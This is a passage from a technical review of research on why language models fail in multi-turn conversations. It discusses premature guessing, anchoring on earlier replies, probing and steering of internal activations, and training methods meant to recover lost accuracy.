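Raters who judge single replies can't see the persistent loss rL, so under the formula their threshold drops to 50 percent. They may also underestimate w if a wrong guess looks plausible. Once the loss they see from a wrong guess is no greater than the loss from a question, they rate guessing higher no matter how unlikely the guess is to be right.

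Asking questions also has drawbacks. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) penalises models for extra turns. The reasoning model K2-Think V2 scored badly despite a fairly high success rate because it took too many turns. Longer conversations may also reduce accuracy. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen and colleagues had the simulated user add two clarifying questions that left the task unchanged, and average accuracy fell by 4.43 points.

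Some researchers train models with rewards that weigh answering against asking. *When and What to Ask* (2026) deducts 2 points for answering while information is still missing and awards up to 1 point for a well-aimed question. A fixed penalty suits requests that certainly lack something important, but it doesn't teach a model when a likely guess is good enough. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) instead varies the penalty for asking a question during training.

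The example leaves out a third option, waiting. A short acknowledgement is less work for the user than a question, and in the sharded setting it has almost no downside until the last turn because the next fact will arrive anyway.

### The argument from ambiguity

Liu and colleagues conclude that neither larger models nor better training alone can close the gap between what users mean and how models interpret it. Their argument has six steps:

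1. A user has an intent, I, and personal habits of expression. Each message leaves out part of the intent, and different intents can lead to the same words.
2. The model sees only the conversation so far, C. Its chance of giving a response R combines how well it infers the intent with how well it carries that intent out:

   P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C), summed over all possible intents.

3. This formula assumes that once the intent is known, the rest of the conversation has no effect on the response. Liu and colleagues also assume that a model's ability to carry out a clear intent is stable, so the drop in scores must come from inferring the intent.
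4. Facts that the user left out are absent from C. Uncertainty about the intent, measured by the entropy H(I | C), therefore stays high for any reader.
5. The model fills the gap with what an average user would want. A larger model estimates the average better but knows no more about this particular user.
6. Only additional information can reduce the uncertainty. Liu and colleagues propose using a record of the user's past conversations, K, so that H(I | C, K) is much lower than H(I | C).

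The argument works well for opening messages, since even a highly skilled model cannot know how many snowballs Jay wants before the user mentions it. But the limit applies only to guessing. If the model asks, C gains the missing fact from the user's answer. Liu and colleagues object that users expect immediate answers, but that concerns what users will tolerate, not what a model can find out.

### A mediator that rewrites the conversation

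The proposed solution puts a second model, the "mediator", between the user and the assistant. The mediator reads the transcript and rewrites the user's request as one complete instruction, and the assistant answers that instead.

The mediator follows written rules that another model, the "refiner", derives from examples. Each example pairs a failed sharded conversation with the single-message version that the model solved. Liu and colleagues drew these examples from five problems per task, which they removed from the test. They also put the remaining shards in a logical order, so that a user would not change something before mentioning it.

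The table shows average scores on the four right-or-wrong tasks over five runs.

| Model | Full | Sharded | With mediator | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

The paper gives GPT-5.2's full score as 92.7, but its four task scores average 91.1.

The mediator helped most on Actions, where scores rose by 40 to 46 points. Actions also gained the most when Li and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies. Database scores hardly changed in that experiment but rose by 13 to 24 points with the mediator, which also gathers the scattered facts into one message.

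However, this success doesn't support the theory behind the method. The mediator has no record of an individual user's habits. It receives the same transcript as the assistant, plus general rules from a few other problems. One of the published rules is to collect the details that the user provided and ignore the AI's responses. If that is enough to recover more than half of the loss, the missing information must have been in the transcript.

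Liu and colleagues come close to acknowledging this when they compare the mediator with Mem0, a system that stores facts from a conversation and retrieves them later. Mem0 raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 56.5. They explain that the model usually already has the facts but fails to work out how they apply to the current request. This is plausible, but it contradicts the fourth step of their argument, which requires the facts to be absent.

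### Why ambiguity can't explain the whole failure

By the last turn of a completed sharded conversation, the user has supplied every fact. If S stands for those facts and A for the model's replies, then

H(I | S, A) ≤ H(I | S).

This holds for entropy in general. Additional text can't, on average, make an ideal reader less certain. The right-hand side corresponds to the concatenated setting, where models do almost as well as with the original instruction, so the facts are clear enough to solve most of the problems. An ideal reader of the whole conversation would do at least as well, apart from occasional errors by the simulated user.

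The argument for impossibility does not distinguish an ideal reader from an actual model. The entropy in the fourth step limits what anyone could infer from the conversation. The P(I | C) in the second step is what a particular model infers, which may be much worse and which training can improve. In *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026), for example, training brought five small models to between 92 and 100 percent of their single-message accuracy on math, without any record of the users' past conversations.

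The assumption in the third step is also doubtful, because it rules out one form of anchoring. When Qwen3-4B calculated the income from John's tree, it interpreted the question correctly but reused a wrong volume from an earlier turn. The conversation affected the calculation itself, not just the model's interpretation of the user's intent.

Liu and colleagues report, as evidence of a built-in limit, that the relative loss in the original study by Laban and colleagues was about 60 percent for all models. That figure matches the share of their score that models kept, not the share they lost. Laban and colleagues attribute the similarity between models partly to how they measured the loss, since weaker models had fewer points to lose.

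The similarity also disappears within individual tasks. On Actions, OLMo-2-13B kept 25 percent of its full score and Llama 3.3-70B 75 percent. In Liu and colleagues' own results for Code, GPT-5.2 kept 47 percent and DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking 80 percent. If the users' wording imposed a fixed penalty, models that received the same facts should not differ this much.

The Database task comes closer to the predicted pattern. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, seven of the eight models scored between 36 and 43 percent on it over several turns, although all seven scored above 85 percent with a single message. But this range is not a fixed ceiling either, because training raised one of the seven, Google's Gemma 4 26B, from 42 to 64 percent.

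A wrong guess may still persist because the user's replies are ambiguous. Liu and colleagues point out that a model can mistake the user's next fact for approval of its previous answer. In the physical therapy conversation, the model might have taken the user's silence about the invented insurance as agreement. One of the mediator's rules addresses this by treating any solution the user hasn't explicitly approved as unsatisfactory.

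In the recap test, the user says that the earlier answers were wrong and lists all the facts again. GPT-4o still corrected fewer than half of its failures, although it would have solved most of the same problems from a fresh message. Mistaking the user's silence for agreement can't explain that difference.

### Mistaking a guess for evidence

*Shaking the foundations*, a 2021 DeepMind paper by Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, offers a theory of why wrong guesses persist. It describes "auto-suggestive delusions", in which a model treats its own output as information about the world.

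A language model first learns from text by people who often knew things that the text doesn't explain. When such a text names a paper's author, that is good evidence of who wrote the paper. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that can't identify a paper's author and randomly guesses "Maxwell". The guess is then part of the input the model uses to produce the next word, and the model may treat it as if an informed person had written it.

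The mistake has a simple mathematical form. Let θ be the unknown fact, a the model's statement about it, and o what the user says next. A reader who takes the statement as evidence calculates

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that a model should leave out the middle term when the model itself made the statement, because its own guess carries no new information about θ.

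With invented numbers, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that Maxwell wrote the paper. Informed writers name Maxwell 95 percent of the time when that is correct and 5 percent of the time when it isn't. A model that reads its own guess as an informed statement would raise the probability to

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 83 percent.

It should have stayed at 20 percent.

The theory fits the invented insurance well, because the model's statement was the only apparent evidence about it and nothing in the user's later messages counted against it. It fits less well when the user supplies a fact that plainly contradicts the guess, since strong evidence in o should outweigh the model's statement. It also doesn't explain GPT-5.2's mistake with the tea, where the model dropped a correct total.

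It is uncertain whether today's chat models have this delusion. Their input labels each message as the user's or the assistant's, so they could learn to give their own statements less weight. Ortega and colleagues show that suitable training can teach a model to treat its outputs as actions instead of evidence, so whether a model has the delusion depends on its training.

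## Whether models register internally that information is missing

A model that guesses too early may have failed to detect that a fact was missing, or it may have detected the gap and answered anyway. A model that doesn't detect gaps has to learn to recognise them, whereas one that does needs only to act on them. Both failures can produce the same confident guess, so to distinguish them, researchers look at what the model computes before it replies.

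### Reading a model's activations with a probe

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at every layer. Qwen3-4B, for example, has 36 layers and uses 2,560 numbers per token at each layer.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations. To build one, researchers run a model on many questions, some complete and some lacking a fact, and record the activations. The probe learns a weight for each number in the list. For a new question, it calculates

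P(fact missing) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b),

where the h's are activations, the w's are weights, b is a constant and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model itself doesn't change. If the probe works on questions outside its training data, the activations must contain information about whether a question is complete.

Language models often register internally that information is missing. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, probed three small models to detect whether a question lacked context such as a time or place. The probes classified 91 to 97 percent of questions correctly, and a few neurons, sometimes only one, carried most of the signal.

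A model may not use the information that a probe finds, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out. A probe's failure to find information also doesn't prove that the information is absent. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a simple probe can miss information that a more complex one would recover.

### Detecting the gap and answering anyway

The clearest evidence that models answer despite detecting a gap comes from math problems with missing or faulty conditions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave 1,000 such problems to five reasoning models and told them to reply "I don't know" if the information was insufficient. Most of the models answered or reached the length limit on more than half of the problems. Given a problem that used an undefined operation, one model wrote in its reasoning that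 the problem might lack information, then kept looking for a solution until it reached the limit.

The researchers also interrupted the reasoning and asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable. The models often gave the right explanation, but they could already tell from the request that something was wrong. The probe results don't depend on such a hint. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning progressed, and most were right more than 80 percent of the time by the end. Some of that increase may come from the reasoning text, since after a model writes "the problem lacks information," its activations will probably reflect those words.

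Liu and colleagues then used a probe to monitor the reasoning and encouraged abstention when the probe indicated that information was missing. Abstention on unanswerable problems rose by 24 to 53 percentage points, while accuracy on answerable ones fell by at most 2.5. Developers can therefore use the signal, but this result doesn't show that an unmodified model uses it.

### Changing the signal

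To find out whether a signal affects a model's behavior, researchers have to change it. In activation steering, they subtract the average activations for complete questions from the average for incomplete ones, which gives a direction v. They then add a multiple of it while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv.

A positive α makes the activations look more like those for an incomplete question, and a negative α does the reverse.

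In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) tested the effect of a linear direction in models' activations on answers to questions about short passages. Adding the direction made two models abstain on 96.8 percent of unanswerable questions, and subtracting it reduced this to 19.4 percent. But adding it also made them abstain on 95.2 percent of the questions that the passage did answer, so the direction may control refusal more than the detection of missing facts. The researchers had also chosen it from many candidates because it raised the probability of the word "unanswerable", so some effect on abstention was to be expected. Still, the direction also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, which links detection to abstention.

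Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, used more closely matched questions. For example, they asked when the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out, then asked the same question without the year, so that it could refer to several films. Adding the direction derived from these questions to the middle layers of Qwen3-4B increased abstention, subtracting it reduced abstention, and random directions had no effect. When a user asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, the unsteered model confidently gave a wrong answer, 1940. The steered model noted in its reasoning that there were several bills and asked which one the user meant. Here too, steering made the model abstain more often on clear questions.

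Other experiments support the link between internal signals and abstention. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), steering Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence reduced its abstention rate from 66.5 to 7.0 percent. *TRAPSBench* (2026) found that in a model that processes video, a direction derived from badly posed questions also controlled abstention when the video lacked the evidence needed to answer.

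All of these experiments used single questions. In a conversation, the model would have to register at every turn that information is still missing, with its own earlier guesses in its input.

### Labelling every turn of a conversation

In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues at ITMO University in Saint Petersburg tested whether the signal carries over to conversations. They generated 504 conversations about math problems, small Python functions and sentences based on data records. As in the sharded setting, the user revealed one fact per turn, in random order.

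Each task had a "sufficiency set", the facts that together determine the answer. A conversation counted as underspecified until the user had revealed the whole set, and as answerable from then on. In 21 percent of conversations, the user completed the set before the last turn, so a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the last turn.

Eight of the authors checked the labels, so the audit wasn't independent. They made 728 judgements and flagged about a quarter of the math and code cases but almost none of the data ones. Usually the problem was that the sufficiency set included a fact that only confirmed what a reader would assume anyway, so the label changed to "answerable" too late. A model from a different family than the one that wrote the conversations then removed such facts under rules set in advance. The researchers dropped 81 conversations, mostly math problems in which the question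 itself came last. This left 423 conversations with 1,661 labelled states, where each state is the conversation up to and including one user message.

### Probes in conversation

The researchers first trained probes on single questions. The probes worked well on new questions from the same dataset and fairly well on a different dataset with the same kind of gap. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random incomplete case higher than a random complete one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Probes trained on one set of math problems scored 0.77 to 0.97 on another. Transfer between math problems and questions about passages gave scores from 0.17 to 0.94, depending on the model, the datasets and the direction.

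The researchers ran the conversations with four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and read each model's activations just before it replied to each turn. The table shows how well different classifiers identified the underspecified states. The last column compares only states with the same turn number, because early turns are more likely to be underspecified.

| Classifier | AUROC, all turns | AUROC, same turn number |
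|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on single questions, at its best layer | 0.77–0.85 | 0.51–0.79 |
| Probe trained on conversations | 0.93–0.94 | 0.76–0.86 |
| Word frequencies in the user's messages | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Position relative to the conversation's length | 0.93 | 0.70–0.88 |

On conversations, the single-question probes did best in the first layer or two, which probably reflect the wording more than the meaning. In the later layers, where they had worked well on single questions, they scored only 0.20 to 0.55 for three of the four models. In 74 to 98 percent of conversations, they also indicated too early that the user had said enough. This shows only that the probes fail to transfer from single questions to conversations. Although it resembles premature answering, it isn't evidence that the model has registered the conversation as complete.

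Probes trained on conversations did much better, so the activations contain information about the gap. But with the turn number held fixed, a classifier that used only the frequencies of the user's words did about as well. The activations may therefore contain little more than a record of what the user has said, so these results don't show that the model has worked out what is missing.

The model's own replies account for part of the difference between conversations and single questions. When the researchers left these replies out of Granite 4.1-8B's input, the single-question probe improved from 0.789 to 0.829. This is weak evidence that past replies obscure the signal, because the improvement is small, comes from one model, and is similar in size to the difference of about 0.05 made by whether an earlier reply had hit the length limit.

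### Using the probe to decide when to ask

The researchers also made the model ask a clarifying question whenever a probe trained on other conversations gave a 50 percent or higher chance that information was missing. A simulated user answered with one fact it had not yet revealed.

In one conversation, Maria bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, donates a quarter of them and sells the rest for $2 each, which raises

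6 × 12 × ¾ × $2 = $108.

After the user mentioned the 6 trays, the probe estimated a 99.5 percent chance that information was missing, and Qwen3.5-9B asked how many muffins each tray held. At the next turn the estimate was 79 percent, and the model asked about the price. Once the user gave the price, the estimate fell to 35 percent and the model answered $144. The user then mentioned the donation, and the model corrected its answer to $108. The probe had missed this gap, but a person probably would have too, since nothing suggested a donation. Its estimate for the complete conversation was slightly higher, at 40 percent, although nothing was missing by then.

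The table shows the percentage of conversations that ended with a correct result.

| Model | No gate | Probe gate | Gate using the true labels | Gate that asks until no facts are left | Recap before the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.4 | 69.3 | 72.1 | 82.0 | 83.7 |
| Granite 4.1-8B | 59.8 | 68.1 | 68.1 | 71.9 | 82.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 50.6 | 58.4 | 66.0 | 75.4 | 63.1 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 81.1 | 85.3 | 86.1 | 91.5 | 85.6 |

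Without a gate, 92 to 99 percent of conversations contained a premature answer. The probe gate reduced this to between 23 and 69 percent, but success rose significantly in only two models and fell significantly in Qwen3.5-9B. Perfect detection would have added at most 8 points to the probe gate's results. With the probe gate, the success rates of conversations with and without a premature answer differed by at most 4 points in every model.

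This is evidence against the idea that premature answers are the main cause of failure, but it isn't conclusive. Most of the answers that got past the gate probably came when the conversation already looked complete, as with the muffins, and such answers may be easier to revise than a wild guess in the first turn. Asking questions may also offset the benefit of waiting, since Chen and colleagues found that even clarifying questions that leave the task unchanged can reduce accuracy.

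The gate that continued the questions until the user had no facts left to give beat the other gates in every model. It can't work in practice because it requires knowing how many facts the user has, but its result suggests that waiting helps. Avoiding answers without essential facts can't be the only reason, because the gate with the true labels already delayed the answer until the user had given those facts.

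Kamiński and colleagues conclude that the main remaining problem is how models use a clarification once they have it. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from training experiments on conversations about finance. The ITMO researchers planned a steering experiment but did not run it, so their results don't show whether the signal influences when a model answers in conversation.

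### Looking for traces of anchoring

Anchoring might leave its own trace in the activations. Li and colleagues, who replaced individual replies with "Acknowledged", looked for this trace in Qwen3-14B. They compared the model's activations with and without the replacement, for 603 of these replacements in 118 conversations. They measured the difference at the end of each later user message as 1 minus the cosine similarity, which is 0 when the two activation vectors point in the same direction.

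Within the same conversation, replacements that improved the final answer changed the later activations more than those that made no difference. The average gap was small (0.0034) but statistically significant. Pooling all the tasks reversed the pattern because the two groups contained different mixes of tasks. Some gap is also expected, since a model that gives a different answer must have computed something differently.

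To test whether the changed activations caused the improvement, the researchers restored the original activations at the last user message, one layer at a time. If those activations carried the effect of the old reply, restoring them should have removed the benefit of replacing that reply. On the captioning task, restoring them appeared to reduce the benefit, but the results were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

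How much the model attended to a reply did not predict whether replacing it would help. Blocking attention to the reply had a clear effect on Actions and on a second set of captioning conversations, but not on Code.

### Agents that settle on an approach early

*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026), a study from Snowflake AI Research, seems to address anchoring more directly, but in agents (models that work through a task in steps and use tools) rather than in conversations with a user. Llama 3.1-70B answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, many of which require combining facts from several documents, ten times each. In each attempt, it searched for evidence for up to 25 steps.

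The researchers calculated the average cosine similarity between activations at the fourth step of different runs of the same question. They call high similarity "representational commitment". Questions with more similar activations had less variation in the number of steps the agent took (correlation −0.35). Two other models showed the same pattern.

Much of this arises because runs that retrieve the same documents have similar activations and proceed similarly. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted the variation better (−0.63), and once the researchers controlled for this, the link with activations disappeared. The link was also absent on hard questions. Average activation similarity did not differ significantly between questions the agent usually got right (0.90) and those where it consistently gave the same wrong answer (0.93).

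Mehta and Datta say that their measure detects stability but can't show that an agent committed too soon. They also never observed an agent rejecting evidence that should have changed its conclusion, which anchoring would require.

Telling the agent to commit to a strategy reduced the variation by 28 percent compared with adding neutral text of the same length, but did not change accuracy significantly. In a trial of only five questions, steering the activations directly made the agent more consistent on two. On the other three it had no effect or slightly increased the variation, and it sometimes disrupted the agent's reasoning.

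## Training models to wait or to start afresh

Researchers have tested the two explanations further by training models. If premature answers cause failures in conversation, training a model to wait should reduce them. Training it to answer from the user's facts, whatever it wrote earlier, should help if anchoring is the cause. But training on conversations may also make a model better at them overall, so a higher score does not by itself show that the model has lost the targeted habit. The most useful results therefore include a comparison with training that does not target the habit.

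### Telling the model that facts may be missing

The simplest remedy involves no training. Laban and colleagues' note about missing details was a single sentence in GPT-4o's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation), and it also allowed the model to ask for clarification. The table shows the note's effect on each task in the sharded setting.

| System prompt | Math | Actions | Database | Code | Average |
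|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 67.9 | 65.0 | 42.3 | 61.3 | 59.1 |
| With the added sentence | 68.7 | 59.0 | 45.2 | 68.0 | 60.2 |

The average gain of 1.1 points is about 3 percent of what GPT-4o loses between the full and sharded settings. Code improved by almost 7 points, but Actions lost 6. The paper reports that the sentence affected the model's behavior, but not how often the model still answered too early, so the result can't show whether the model kept answering early or waited and gained little from it.

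A stricter instruction did little better. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, told Qwen3-8B to check before every reply whether it had all the necessary conditions, and to hold back its answer if it didn't. Its accuracy on sharded math problems rose from 65.9 to 67.0 percent. Telling it instead to restate the current goal before each reply raised accuracy to 72.8 percent.

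### Rewarding models for waiting

In reinforcement learning, a program can score a model's attempts at a task in place of human raters. Training then makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

On math problems, the reward usually depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, argue that this encourages guessing, because a model may be rewarded for a guess but never for admitting that facts are missing. *ICPO* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning makes models overconfident when a request is incomplete.

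Li and colleagues propose RLAAR, a method that adds a reward for abstention. The model trains on sharded conversations, and by default about one in ten of them ends before the user has supplied all the facts.

| What the user has revealed by the end | Last reply that earns 1 | Last reply that earns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| All the facts | The correct answer | A wrong answer or an abstention |
| Only some of the facts | The word "Abstain" | Any attempt at an answer |

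Only the last reply determines the reward, but the model isn't told which turn will be the last. Any early reply might be the one that is scored, so the model has an incentive to abstain until it has enough facts.

At first, a model rarely gets a long conversation right, so it has few rewards to learn from. The researchers therefore start with complete questions and record the average reward. They then split the questions into two shards, and add another shard each time the average reward reaches 80 percent of its starting level. A model that averaged 0.9 on complete questions, for example, would have to reach 0.72 before moving on. After five shards, the number varies at random.

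One of the paper's examples shows the intended change. A user asks how many vines Steve needs to grow his cherry tomatoes. The untrained model immediately assumes that Steve wants 10 plants and answers 10 vines. By the last turn, the user has explained that Steve eats 6 tomatoes a day, twice as many as his girlfriend, and that a vine produces 3 a week. The model then divides 30 tomatoes a week by 3 and again answers 10 vines, although the facts give 63 tomatoes a week, not 30. The trained model writes "Abstain" after the early messages and finally gives the correct answer:

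(6 + 3) × 7 / 3 = 21 vines.

The researchers trained three small Qwen models on math and code problems. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B in percent. Its last row covers only conversations with missing facts, where GPT-4o judged whether the model had recognized that it could not answer yet.

| Measure, before → after training | Math | Code | Database | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all shards in one message | 88.4 → 87.2 | 60.0 → 63.2 | 76.0 → 77.6 | 99.0 → 97.4 |
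| Correct, sharded | 72.8 → 82.2 | 35.0 → 44.8 | 46.1 → 63.2 | 48.5 → 52.3 |
| Abstained when facts were missing | 39.1 → 80.8 | 28.9 → 72.3 | 31.1 → 69.7 | 34.7 → 69.7 |

On average, the model's sharded score rose from 62.6 to 75.1 percent of its concatenated score, which closes a third of the gap. Scores on the Database and Actions tasks improved even though the training included neither.

The abstention figures need careful interpretation, because a model that never answered would score 100. The paper does not report how often the trained models abstained after the user had supplied every fact, but such abstentions do lower the sharded score. Their effect is clear in a further experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, in which the researchers varied the share of training conversations that ended with facts missing.

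| Training conversations with missing facts | Sharded score as a share of concatenated | Abstained when facts were missing |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| None | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% (default) | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 20% | 70.8% | 69.5% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 40% | 47.1% | 80.3% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

When half the training conversations lacked necessary facts, the model became so reluctant to answer that its sharded score collapsed. Li and colleagues explain that abstaining is much easier to learn than solving problems, so rewarding it too often teaches the model to abstain from everything.

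In the row with no incomplete conversations, the model got no reward for abstaining and abstained less often than before training, but its relative score still rose by 5.5 points. Practice with multi-turn problems must have produced that gain. Adding the abstention reward raised the score by another 7.6 points, so learning to wait probably accounts for a little over half of the total improvement. This is fairly direct evidence that premature answers do harm, though it comes from one very small model.

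Learning to abstain did not always help. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro instead, its abstention rate rose from 33.5 to 49.0 percent, but its relative score rose only from 62.6 to 62.7 percent. The imitation training also lowered the model's concatenated scores on all four tasks, which may have hidden some benefit from waiting.

### Rewarding answers that fit the complete instruction

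In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, where they traced most failures to earlier replies, Chen and colleagues leave those replies in place and train only the model's final reply. They call their method reinforcement learning with single-turn anchors (RLSTA). Here, an "anchor" is not an early error but a trusted reference, namely how the model itself responds when it receives the complete instruction in one message.

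The researchers first filter the training conversations. They keep a conversation only if

accuracy from the complete instruction > accuracy from the conversation.

This selects problems that the model can solve more often when the conversation doesn't get in the way. For each remaining conversation, the model writes eight possible last replies, and each receives the reward

R = Rᵥ + Rₛ / 8.

Rᵥ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Rₛ measures how likely the original model would have been to write the same reply after reading the complete instruction:

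Rₛ = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where the p's are the probabilities it would have given to each of the reply's n tokens. Suppose a reply had only three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6. Their product is 0.27, so Rₛ is the cube root, about 0.65. The total reward would be 1.08 if the answer were correct and 0.08 if it were wrong.

A wrong reply can never receive a higher reward than a correct one, but the second term favors replies that would make sense without the earlier conversation. In the problem about John's physical therapy, the complete instruction doesn't mention insurance, so a reply that deducts 80 percent for insurance is wrong and would also be unlikely given that instruction alone. The trained model, given the same misleading history, calculated the correct cost of $3,000.

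The table compares this method with plain reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy of the untrained model, the model after plain reinforcement learning, and the model after RLSTA. All the training conversations were about math.

| Model | Math, facts added one at a time | Math, wrong numbers corrected | Code, facts added one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
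| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.3 / 63.6 / 71.5 | 60.3 / 73.4 / 74.5 | 22.0 / 19.0 / 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.8 / 80.3 / 85.7 | 66.9 / 83.6 / 82.2 | 31.2 / 33.6 / 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.2 / 83.9 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 88.2 / 89.8 | 37.0 / 47.2 / 55.2 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 47.0 / 60.8 / 64.9 | 58.5 / 62.0 / 64.0 | 14.0 / 19.0 / 20.5 |

When the user added facts one at a time, plain reinforcement learning achieved between 51 and 77 percent of RLSTA's gain on math. General practice does not account for all of that, because the filtered conversations tend to mislead the model, and rewarding correct answers in them already teaches it to ignore misleading replies. Using conversations whose early replies were harmless would give a cleaner comparison.

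In the middle column, the first message already looks complete, so the model has no reason to wait and an improvement can't come from abstaining. Qwen2.5-7B still improved by about 15 points, which suggests that it learned to revise its earlier work.

Two other results support that interpretation. The researchers report comparable results for a variant without the reward for correct answers, in which the models learned only from their own single-message behavior. The models therefore could already solve these problems. GPT-4o also rated the similarity of the last two replies again after training. They were less alike in conversations that had led the original model to a wrong answer, but remained similar in those that had led it to a correct one.

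Qwen2.5-3B produced the raw conversations for all four models, so three of them learned partly or wholly from another model's mistakes. At least in training, it made little difference which model had written the misleading replies. Llama 3.2-3B reached an average accuracy of 50.0 percent when it had generated the raw conversations itself, and 49.8 percent when Qwen2.5-3B had generated them.

The researchers also tested CollabLLM, an earlier method that trains a model to ask the user for more information. Llama 3.1-8B's multi-turn math accuracy was 44.3 percent before training, 43.3 percent after training with CollabLLM, and 65.4 percent after training with RLSTA. The paper does not report how often the CollabLLM-trained model asked questions in this test, so the result does not show that asking is useless.

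### Matching the complete instruction token by token

Lin and colleagues also use the complete instruction as a reference, but with a method called distillation, in which a "student" model learns to match the probabilities of a "teacher". Their version, canonical-context on-policy distillation (CCOPD), uses the same model in both roles:

1. The student reads a sharded conversation in which the user has supplied every fact. The model's earlier replies are still there. It then writes a final answer.
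2. The teacher, a copy that doesn't change during training, reads only the complete instruction. At each point in the student's answer, it calculates how likely each possible next token would be.
3. Training adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The teacher receives only the facts that the user has given the student, without the conversation. "On-policy" means that the student is trained on its own answers, including their mistakes, rather than on a fixed set of example answers.

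The quantity that training reduces is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the tokens of the final answer. At each token, it is

D = Σ p × ln(p / q), summed over all possible next tokens,

where p is the student's probability for a token and q is the teacher's. It is zero when they agree. Suppose that the student is about to state John's cost and gives 80 percent probability to $600 and 20 percent to $3,000, while the teacher gives 1 and 99 percent. Treating each amount as one token,

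D = 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.01) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.99) = 3.19.

If the student instead gave $600 a probability of only 2 percent, D would be about 0.004. The penalty is large when the student gives a high probability to something that the teacher gives a very low probability, such as an answer based on invented insurance.

CCOPD trains the model only on its final answer, because a teacher that knew all the facts would mislead the model about what to write before the user has supplied them. It therefore doesn't directly teach the model to wait, which makes it a more specific test of anchoring than RLAAR. But the researchers did not examine whether training also changed the model's earlier replies.

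Training Qwen3-8B on 6,000 math conversations raised its accuracy on sharded math problems from 65.9 to 82.5 percent. Its accuracy on complete instructions stayed at 90.2 percent, so training closed 68 percent of the gap between the two. Replacing the untrained model's earlier replies with neutral acknowledgements raised its accuracy almost as much, to 80.6 percent. At least on these problems, most of the loss seems to come from the content of the model's earlier replies.

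Another test rules out waiting as the explanation. The researchers gave both versions of the model a complete math problem, an assistant message with a wrong answer (usually one more than the correct number), and a user request for the final answer. The untrained model's accuracy fell from 90.2 to 33.0 percent, but the trained model still got 89.3 percent right. Both received the same history, so the difference must come from how they used it.

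The trained model did almost as well when the wrong answer appeared as a hint in the user's message (88.3 percent, compared with 63.1 for the untrained model). It may have learned to solve the problem without relying on any answer already in the text, whoever supplied it. This is useful when the answer is wrong, but the test did not include correct hints.

A model could also avoid anchoring by ignoring everything it had said before, which would make it bad at conversation. To check for this, the researchers had the trained model choose a random number during the conversation and later add it to the answer. Its accuracy was 82.5 percent, the same as without the extra step. The model could still use an earlier reply when the task explicitly required it, although remembering one number is an easy case.

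Instructing the trained model to check for missing conditions before every reply lowered its accuracy from 82.5 to 77.7 percent. Lin and colleagues suggest that these checks are sometimes wrong and give the model new errors to anchor on.

Two related methods also train the earlier replies. *MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write each reply much as it would if its previous replies were missing from the conversation. This should stop a mistake from passing from one reply to the next, but it doesn't reward waiting. *Found in Conversation* (Chen and colleagues) first trains a model to wait or ask for missing facts, then uses distillation to improve its final answer. The models tended to wait too long after the first stage, but after both stages they had recovered 75 to 100 percent of the performance they had lost on math.

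### Comparing the gains

The papers use different measures, but most report enough to calculate a model's sharded score as a share of its score when it receives the whole task at once. The table averages this share over Math, Code, Database and Actions. The share is relative to the score on the original instruction for MAIGO and to the score on the concatenated shards for the other methods.

| Method | Habit it targets | Training tasks | Model | Share kept, before → after | Gap closed |
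|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAAR | Premature answers | Math, Code | Qwen3-8B | 63% → 75% | 33% |
| RLAAR | Premature answers | Math, Code | Qwen2.5-7B | 55% → 76% | 48% |
| RLSTA | Anchoring | Math | Qwen2.5-7B | 55% → 74% | 44% |
| CCOPD | Anchoring | Math | Qwen3-8B | 65% → 89% | 68% |
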